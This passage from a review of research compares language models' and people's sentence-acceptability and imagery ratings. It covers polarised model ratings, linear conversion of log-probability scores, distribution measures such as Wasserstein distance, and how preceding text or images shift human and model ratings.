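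These are ratings of social impressions, not acceptability. Most of GPT-5's formality and carefulness ratings were multiples of 5, which may be partly because the models typed numbers while people used a slider.

### Polarisation is not universal

Models have given extreme ratings in other language tasks too. Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2025), in *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, asked four models to rate 144 statements of the form "If A, then B" from 0 to 100. One example is "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working", which sounds odd because the socks have nothing to do with the television. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave mostly very high or very low ratings. These were not accidents of sampling, because it gave nearly the same ratings in each of five runs. The intraclass correlation for its acceptability ratings, roughly the share of the variance that comes from differences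 between statements, was 0.92.

*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) compared how people and a model judged someone's ability from sentences with "even" or "only". People's average ratings were 2.07 for "even" and 4.31 for "only", and the model's were 1.41 and 5.00. The difference between the two ratings was in the same direction for both, but the model's was about 1.6 times as large.

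The distribution of ratings depends on the task as well as the model. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) had models score texts on scales of 3 to 21 points. For sentiment, 39 to 48 per cent of texts received low scores and 32 to 44 per cent received high ones. For political leaning, 44 to 67 per cent fell in the middle. The human sentiment scores were fairly similar to the models', although people used the middle category somewhat more. Polarised model ratings are therefore a fault only if the human ratings are less polarised. A set that mixes clean sentences with badly garbled ones should produce many ratings at both ends.

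The main counter-example for grammar is *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople* (Qiu, Duan and Cai, 2024), in which the February 2023 version of ChatGPT rated 2,355 example sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry* 50 times each. On a seven-point scale, the gap between its average ratings of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences was almost identical to people's. When it scored sentences relative to a reference sentence, its gap was smaller than people's (0.91 against 1.06 standard deviations).

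However, Qiu and colleagues converted the ratings to z-scores first, which removes most of the difference that polarisation makes. Their results show that ChatGPT distinguished the two groups about as clearly as people did, relative to the spread of its own ratings, but not that it used the seven-point scale as people do.

In a third experiment, Qiu and colleagues asked ChatGPT and people to choose the better of two sentences. ChatGPT was right 88 per cent of the time, and people were right 89 per cent. But across pairs, the share of ChatGPT's runs that chose the grammatical sentence correlated at only 0.39 with the share of people who did. The researchers' statistical model put the typical log-odds of a correct choice at about 21 for ChatGPT and 3 for people, which suggests that ChatGPT's 50 answers were nearly unanimous on most pairs. People disagreed with one another on many more pairs.

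### Putting log-probability on a rating scale

Log-probabilities have no rating scale, so it makes little sense to describe them as polarised or not, as one can with GPT-4o's ratings. The shape of their distribution also depends on the formula used, since perplexity spreads out the least probable sentences more than MeanLP does.

To compare them with ratings, a researcher has to convert them, usually with a straight line fitted to human ratings. With x for a sentence's score, y for its human rating, and bars for averages, the prediction is

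ŷ = ȳ + b(x − x̄)

The slope b determines how widely the predictions spread. Let k be the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the human ratings, and r the Pearson correlation between scores and ratings. The average squared error, in units of the human variance, is

error = 1 + k² − 2kr = (1 − r²) + (k − r)²

The first term, 1 − r², is the same for every slope. The second is zero only when k = r, so the line with the smallest error always produces predictions with r times the human standard deviation, or 75 per cent of it if r is 0.75. The predictions vary less because the score predicts ratings imperfectly, and the safest guess for an uncertain case is close to the average.

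A researcher can instead choose a slope that makes the spreads equal. Then k = 1 and the error rises to 2(1 − r).

| Correlation r | Spread of best-fitting predictions | Error with the best fit | Error with matched spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% of human | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.66 | 66% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Predicting the average human rating for every sentence gives a root-mean-square error of one standard deviation of the ratings. Rescaling the model's scores to match the mean and spread of the human ratings gives the same error when the correlation r between them is 0.5, and a larger error when r is lower. When r is 0.9, this rescaling is almost as accurate as a least-squares fit.

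The correlation of 0.66 is roughly what Tjuatja and colleagues reached with MORCELA and the largest Pythia model. MORCELA's scores are only proportional to acceptability until the slope and intercept from its regression are applied. With that correlation, the resulting predictions would have about two thirds of the spread of the human ratings. They would be z-scores, like the ratings used in the regression, and would need another conversion to become points on the seven-point scale.

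The narrower spread of the predictions matters most for the worst sentences. Suppose human ratings follow a normal distribution with an average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.9, so that people rate about 13 per cent of sentences below 1.5. If r is 0.75, the best-fitting predictions have a standard deviation of 0.675, and only about 7 per cent of them fall below 1.5. Applying that cut-off to the predictions would therefore discard roughly half as many sentences as people would reject. Raising the cut-off would correct the number discarded, but some of the wrong sentences would still be discarded.

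This shrinkage happens whenever someone fits a line to an imperfect predictor, including one based on a model's prompted ratings. It is unrelated to the compression effect, in which a preceding text pulls people's ratings towards the middle.

### Measures that detect the mismatch

Correlation ignores the level and spread of ratings, so comparing distributions requires other measures. The variance ratio is the model's variance divided by the human variance. The mean signed error is the average of the model's rating minus the human one, and it shows whether the model rates sentences too high or too low overall. The mean absolute error ignores the sign of each difference and shows how far off a typical rating is.

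The Wasserstein distance compares two distributions without regard to which sentence received which rating. For two sets of equal size, it is the average absolute difference between ratings in the same position after each set is sorted. The table shows these measures for the six sentences from the earlier example. "Best fit" and "matched spread" are the two linear conversions of the model's ratings, and the last row assigns the human ratings to the sentences in reverse order.

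| Ratings | Spearman | Variance ratio | Mean error, signed | Mean error, unsigned | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarised model | 1.00 | 2.44 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Best fit | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Matched spread | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Human ratings reversed | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.60 | 0 |

The best linear fit halves the typical error, from 0.60 to 0.30, so anyone with some human ratings should convert a polarised model's ratings before using them. But the converted ratings all fall between 1.62 and 1.74 or between 3.26 and 3.38, so the gap in the middle remains. When the spread is matched to that of the human ratings, the variance ratio is 1, its ideal value, despite the gap, and only the error and the Wasserstein distance still show a mismatch.

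The reversed ratings have exactly the same distribution as the human ratings, so the Wasserstein distance is 0, but they give the worst sentence the best rating. Distribution measures are therefore useful only alongside a correlation or an error calculated sentence by sentence.

*StereoTales* also fits a line that predicts each model's ratings from the average human ratings. A slope above 1 means that the model exaggerates differences between items, and the slope is 1.43 for the polarised model above. *Item-Mean Surrogates* lists earlier comparisons that used standard deviations, Wasserstein distance or a similarity score based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. The KS statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which give the share of ratings at or below each point on the scale. For the six sentences it is 0.33. The gap is this large at 1.2, for example, because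 half of the model's ratings are at or below that point but only one in six of the human ratings is.

### Possible causes

Jang and colleagues suggest that models may rate sentences differently from people because models have perfect access to earlier words and suffer less interference between memories. The idea comes from *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025). Oh and Linzen argue that models now predict the next word much better than people can, which makes them worse at explaining how people read. One reason is that models train on far more text. An English-speaking child has experienced at most 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion. Another is that a model still has exact access to words that appeared thousands of words earlier.

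One of their examples suggests how memory could affect ratings. People sometimes accept "The keys on the table is rusty" because they take the nearer noun, "table", as the subject. Models make this mistake less often. If only some raters notice the error, the average human rating will be middling, while a model that always detects it could give the sentence a low rating.

But Oh and Linzen base their case on next-word prediction and reading times. Jang and colleagues point out that rating a sentence is a different task, and they leave the question open. The explanation also can't account for the differences between models. InternVL3-8B and GPT-4o both have the whole of a 40-word sentence available when they rate it, yet InternVL3-8B's ratings cluster in the middle of the scale and GPT-4o's cluster at the ends.

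Training a model to follow instructions might also teach it to give decisive answers, which would push its ratings towards the ends of the scale. The studies here do not test this. Nguyen and Rosseel tried base models in a pilot, but these performed poorly and sometimes returned no rating. A better test would compare the probabilities that a base model and its instruction-tuned version assign to "1", "2", "3" and "4" as the next token. That would show the whole distribution of ratings for each sentence, without written answers or repeated runs.

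Those probabilities would also show how the sampling settings affect the ratings. Suppose a model gives "1" a probability of 0.6, "2" a probability of 0.3 and "3" a probability of 0.1, for an average rating of 1.5. Temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, changes each probability p to p^(1/T) and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.7, which Jang and colleagues used for the open models, the probabilities become about 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05, and the average falls to 1.36. At a temperature of 0, the answer is always 1. Low temperatures therefore pull ratings towards the model's most probable answer, which makes them more extreme when that answer is 1 or 4. InternVL3 and Qwen ran at the same temperature, so temperature alone does not explain why their ratings clustered differently.

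The best-supported cause of the difference between model and human rating distributions is that models tend to give certain numbers. In the spelling study, the largest Llama 3.1 model rated formality and carefulness only in multiples of ten. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* found that scores clustered at whole numbers and the midpoint. The choice of scale can also affect how closely models agree with people. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compared 12 people with six models on several kinds of judgment, found the closest agreement on a scale from 0 to 5 and the weakest on one from 0 to 10.

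A preference for round numbers explains clusters on a 100-point scale better than it explains polarisation on a four-point one, where every option is a whole number. Something else would have to explain why GPT-4o favours 1 and 4 over 2 and 3. For sliders, Nguyen and Rosseel propose having people type their ratings as numbers too. If people then also favour multiples of five, part of the mismatch between model and human ratings comes from the questionnaire. They also suggest asking a model to estimate the full distribution of human ratings, instead of repeatedly asking it for a single rating.

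## What preceding text and images do to ratings

Most of the ratings discussed so far come from people who read each sentence on its own, but sentences normally follow other sentences. Researchers have tested the effect of context by keeping the test sentences the same and changing what people read or saw just before them. Preceding text pulls people's ratings towards the middle of the scale, which is called the compression effect. Preceding images barely change people's ratings, but they do change models' ratings.

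### People's ratings after a paragraph of text

Bernardy, Lappin and Lau (2018), in *The Influence of Context on Sentence Acceptability Judgements*, studied this effect using sentences from English Wikipedia and their round-trip translations. Crowd workers rated the sentences from 1 to 4, first in isolation and then within the original document. The surrounding text had not been translated, according to *Information Value* (2023), which reused the ratings. The document raised the ratings of ill-formed sentences most and lowered the ratings of the best ones. Raters also agreed less, with the correlation between one rater and the average of the others falling from 0.628 for isolated sentences to 0.293 for sentences in their documents.

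That study used only text from the sentence's own document, so it could not show whether unrelated text would have the same effect. In 2020, Lau and colleagues had three groups rate the same 250 sentences. One group saw only the sentences. Another first read the three sentences that come before the original in Wikipedia, and the last group first read three consecutive sentences from an unrelated article. To make sure people read the text, the researchers had them pick its topic from four options before showing them the sentence to rate. All three groups received the same rating instructions, which did not ask whether the sentence fitted the text.

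Preceding text changed the sentences' relative ratings very little. Average ratings had a Pearson correlation with the ratings of isolated sentences of 0.94 after relevant text and 0.91 after unrelated text. But relevant text moved high and low ratings toward the middle of the scale. Sentences that scored at least 3.5 on their own lost 0.08 on average, and those that scored at most 1.5 gained 0.45.

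### Cognitive load or discourse coherence?

Lau and colleagues considered two explanations. One, discourse coherence, is that a related passage makes a garbled sentence seem more natural, perhaps because the reader can work out its intended meaning. This would explain why context raises the ratings of bad sentences but not why it lowers those of good ones, and the effect should appear only when the passage is related to the sentence.

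On the cognitive load account, reading a passage uses up attention and leaves less for judging the sentence, so raters make more mistakes. On a scale from 1 to 4, a mistake can only lower the rating of a sentence that would otherwise get a 4, and can only raise the rating of one that would otherwise get a 1. Average ratings near the ends of the scale should therefore move towards the middle after any text.

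Unrelated text also compressed the ratings, which favours the cognitive load explanation. But coherence seems to matter too, because sentences scored higher after relevant text than after unrelated text (p = 1.9 × 10⁻⁸), by about the same amount along the whole scale. Lau and colleagues fitted lines to predict the ratings after each kind of text from the ratings of the same sentences shown alone. The lines differed significantly in height (p = 0.017) but not in slope (p = 0.36).

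A simple formula combines the two effects:

rating after text = rating alone + e × (2.5 − rating alone) + d

Here e is the strength of the pull towards the middle of the scale, and d is the boost from a related passage. If the good sentences average 3.7 on their own and the bad ones 1.3, then e = 0.22 and d = 0.19 reproduce the good sentences' loss of 0.08 and the bad sentences' gain of 0.45. With unrelated text, d would be zero, so bad sentences would gain about 0.26 and good ones would lose the same amount. Lappin describes the same pattern in the plotted ratings, where low ratings rise more and high ratings fall less when the text is relevant.

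It is less clear that mistakes cause the pull. Distracted raters who answer carelessly should agree less with each other, as raters did in the 2018 study. But in the 2020 study, the correlation between one rater and the rest was 0.75 for isolated sentences, 0.73 after relevant text and 0.75 after unrelated text. Raters may instead have become more cautious and avoided the ends of the scale, which is how Jang and colleagues describe the effect of load. Some of the load may have come from the topic question, which the group with isolated sentences did not answer. But the 2018 study found compression without a topic question, so the question is unlikely to be the whole cause.

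Compression could also be a statistical artefact, regression to the mean. Some sentences get very low averages partly by chance, and new raters will tend to rate them higher even if nothing else changes. This effect should be small with about 16 ratings per sentence. The averages in this study have a reliability of about 0.96, so chance alone would shrink a gap of 2.4 points between good and bad sentences by about 0.1, whereas the actual gap shrank by 0.53.

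Lappin reports a more direct check by Jey Han Lau. Ordinary regression treats the isolated ratings as exact, so noise in them makes the fitted line too flat, which can be mistaken for compression. Lau used total least squares, which allows for noise in both sets of ratings, and the compression remained.

Regression to the mean is harder to rule out in Olsen and Padó's *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026). They took 200 sentences with odd meanings, such as "The thunderstorm runs the portrait", and had two small language models invent a situation in which each would make sense. People rated how much sense the sentences made from 1 to 7, and the average rose from about 3.9 without a situation to about 5.3 with one. Both raters gave the thunderstorm sentence a 1 on its own, but it reached 6 after a text in which lightning made the objects in a portrait seem to run.

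Sentences that already made full sense lost points, which Olsen and Padó call compression. But the raters agreed very little (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was 0.164), so much of that loss could be regression to the mean. Regression to the mean cannot explain the rise in the overall average, because it pulls high and low ratings in opposite directions. That rise is probably a strong coherence effect, since the models wrote each text to fit its sentence. The two models' own prompted ratings showed a similar compression, and the line for Llama 3.1 almost matched the line for people.

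### Giving models the same text

Lau and colleagues also put the paragraph before the sentence in each model's input and computed the sentence's probability given that paragraph. For TDLM, they used the paragraph to set the model's record of the topic. The table compares the models' scores with ratings from people who had read the same kind of text. It uses SLOR for predictions from preceding words and PenLP for predictions from words on both sides.

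| Model | Relevant text: sentence only | Relevant text: text and sentence | Unrelated text: sentence only | Unrelated text: text and sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| TDLM | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| XLNet, preceding words | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| XLNet, both sides | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| BERT, lower-case | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

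Relevant text improved every model's correlation with human ratings except TDLM's. Unrelated text usually lowered the correlation slightly. One exception was XLNet when it used words from both sides, perhaps because XLNet needs some text before a sentence to give sensible probabilities. Another was GPT-2 when scored with SLOR, though its PenLP correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.51.

Relevant text improved the models' predictions about as much for ratings by people who had not read it as for ratings by people who had, so the gain does not mean that the models reproduce the text's effect on people. With SLOR, GPT-2's correlation with the ratings of isolated sentences rose from 0.38 to 0.60. A likelier reason for the gain is that the text makes the sentence's topical words less surprising. After a paragraph about Tibetan farming, "yak" is no longer an improbable word, so the paragraph partly corrects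 for word frequency. GPT-2's MeanLP, which has no frequency correction, rose from 0.34 to 0.59 on the same ratings, almost matching its SLOR.

These correlations also cannot show whether the models' scores are compressed, because proportional compression leaves a Pearson correlation unchanged. BERT's score for the sentence alone correlated at 0.70 with both the isolated ratings and those after relevant text. In the 2018 study, the correlations did fall when people rated sentences in their documents, from 0.584 to 0.503 for the LSTM and from 0.640 to 0.557 for TDLM. Bernardy and colleagues attribute the fall to compression, which makes good and bad sentences harder to separate. Proportional compression alone would not lower the correlations, so the raters' lower agreement probably explains much of the fall.

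Compression matters more when converting a score into a rating. A conversion fitted to ratings of isolated sentences would predict about 1.3 for a bad sentence that readers of the whole paragraph rate at 1.75. The conversion should therefore be fitted to ratings from people who saw the sentence in the same setting as the final readers.

The kind of text matters even more for minimal pairs. In *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2022) put up to about 1,000 tokens of text before both sentences of each pair and checked whether GPT-2 and five OPT models still gave the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Unrelated Wikipedia text made almost no difference.

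Preceding acceptable sentences of the same construction raised the models' accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Preceding unacceptable sentences with the same error lowered it by more than 70 points for the largest model, to far below chance, while those with other errors lowered it by at most 20. Overlap in words or grammatical relations could not explain these changes. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models pick up the pattern of errors from the preceding text without instruction. Scoring each sentence in a list separately is therefore safer, because a run of garbled sentences could make the next garbled one look more probable.

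### People's ratings after an image

Jang and colleagues tested images instead of text, using their set of 75 recent sentences and 225 machine-garbled versions. GPT-5 generated an image for each original sentence. One group of people saw the matching image before each sentence, another saw an image from a different sentence, and a third saw no image. Those who saw an image had to pick out its most prominent object before rating the sentence.

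| Condition | Mean rating, originals | Mean rating, garbled versions |
|---|---|---|
| No image | 3.54 | 1.96 |
| Relevant image | 3.54 | 2.02 |
| Unrelated image | 3.53 | 1.94 |

Images hardly changed the average ratings. Jang and colleagues fitted lines by total least squares, as in the check on the text experiment, and found that relevant images slightly raised the ratings of bad sentences. Unrelated images had no significant effect. These results are consistent with a weak coherence effect, with no sign of cognitive load.

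Relevant images raised the ratings of sentences from books fairly evenly, slightly compressed those of news sentences and had no significant effect on those of Wikipedia sentences. Participants found the book sentences the most abstract, and Jang and colleagues suggest that an image may make the content of an ill-formed sentence easier to grasp. These differences are tentative because there were only 75 original sentences across the three genres.

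### Models' ratings after an image

Jang and colleagues gave the models the same image and question, then returned each model's answer to it with the request to rate the sentence. GPT-4o's and Qwen2.5-7B's ratings were compressed compared with their ratings without images, much as people's are after text. InternVL3-8B's ratings moved in the opposite direction, which Jang and colleagues have no explanation for.

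The two models may have responded differently partly because GPT-4o's ratings were already polarised without images, so any disturbance could only move them inwards, whereas InternVL3-8B's mid-scale ratings had room to spread out. The additional question and answer, rather than the image, may have changed the ratings. A control with the same question and a blank image would help to separate these effects. For GPT-4o, the ratings after relevant and unrelated images did not differ significantly, so the content of the image seems to have mattered little.

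Images also affected how well the models' ratings and MeanLP matched people's ratings. The table shows Spearman correlations.

| Model | Prompted rating: no image | Relevant | Unrelated | MeanLP: no image | Relevant | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 | – | – | – |
| InternVL3, 8 billion | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
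| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| InternVL3, 1 billion | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| llava-1.5, 7 billion | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

People's ratings barely changed, so these drops come from the models. MeanLP's correlation with human ratings fell clearly only for the two Qwen models. The correlation for prompted ratings fell much further in the weakest models. With unrelated images, the smaller InternVL3's prompted ratings had almost no correlation with people's, but its MeanLP still had a correlation of 0.70.

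The correlation between MeanLP and prompted ratings also fell, from 0.58 without an image to 0.17 with an unrelated one for the smaller InternVL3, and from 0.76 to 0.68 for Qwen2.5-7B. Jang and colleagues take this as a sign that images widen the gap between a model's internal representation of a sentence and the rating the model gives.

### Can people ignore images better than models can?

Jang and colleagues propose that people can ignore an image when they judge a sentence, because they process images and language differently. A preceding text is harder to ignore because people interpret it in the same way as the sentence. Models, by contrast, compute every later token from input that includes the image. Lappin adds that people's limited memory forces them to filter out what they don't need.

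This explains why text compresses people's ratings and images do not, but it fits the models less well. If every model kept using the image, MeanLP should change in all of them, but it barely changed for InternVL3 and llava-1.5. The explanation also does not predict that some models' ratings would be compressed while another's would spread out.

The comparison between text and images is also indirect, because nobody in these experiments rated the same sentences after both a text and an image. The text results come from 50 Wikipedia sentences and their translations, rated by Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, while the image results come from newer, longer sentences, rated by people on Prolific, another crowdsourcing site. The question about the image may also have been easier than the question about the paragraph's topic, and so put less load on people. Both studies used only English, and Jang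 and colleagues tested only three genres.

A study of single words gives better evidence that people discount unrelated images. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how concrete words are and how easily they bring an image to mind, with and without a picture, and compared the answers with published human ratings. They also had 50 people rate 500 of the words for mental imagery from 1 to 7, with either a blank white image or a photograph retrieved for the word. Three of the researchers judged whether each photograph matched its word.

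| Change in rating, photograph minus blank image | Unrelated photograph | Weak match | Clear match |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +0.05 | +0.38 | +0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | +0.44 | +0.87 | +1.33 |
| Pixtral, 12 billion | +1.65 | +1.65 | +1.91 |

Unrelated photographs left people's ratings almost unchanged but raised both models' ratings. Only 75 of the words had unrelated photographs, and the judges agreed only moderately on which ones. People did respond to photographs that matched the word. The question may encourage this, since a photograph of a thing makes it easier to picture.

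This study also shows how a correlation can improve while the ratings become less accurate. The table gives Qwen2.5-VL's results on all 2,108 words in the imagery task, including two controls (random noise and photographs retrieved for other words). The root-mean-square error measures the typical size of an error, giving more weight to large errors.

| Image shown with the word | Spearman correlation with people | Root-mean-square error | Mean signed error |
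|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.361 | 1.394 | +0.39 |
| Blank white | 0.195 | 1.440 | +0.33 |
| Random noise | −0.019 | 1.584 | +0.31 |
| Photograph for another word | −0.163 | 1.664 | −0.11 |
| Photograph for the word | 0.576 | 1.782 | +1.33 |

With a photograph retrieved for each word, the model ranked the words much better than without an image, but its ratings were further from people's. The photograph raised the ratings of easily pictured words by 1.18 points and those of hard-to-picture words by 0.68 points. This widened the gap between the two groups, which improved the ranking, but it left nearly all the ratings too high. Subtracting the average error from every rating would leave a typical error of 1.19 with the photograph and 1.34 without an image, so the photograph helps after this correction, although hard-to-picture words would still be rated too high.

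Jiang and colleagues also tested whether models can disregard an image when told to. They added an instruction to Qwen2.5-VL's prompt and tried five wordings, one of which told it not to let irrelevant image content influence its rating. On average, the instruction reduced the error by 0.11 points for hard-to-picture words, but in the concreteness task it increased the error by 0.23 points for concrete words, for which the photograph had been useful. Jang and colleagues gave their models no such instruction, so it is unknown whether one would keep images from changing the models' sentence ratings.
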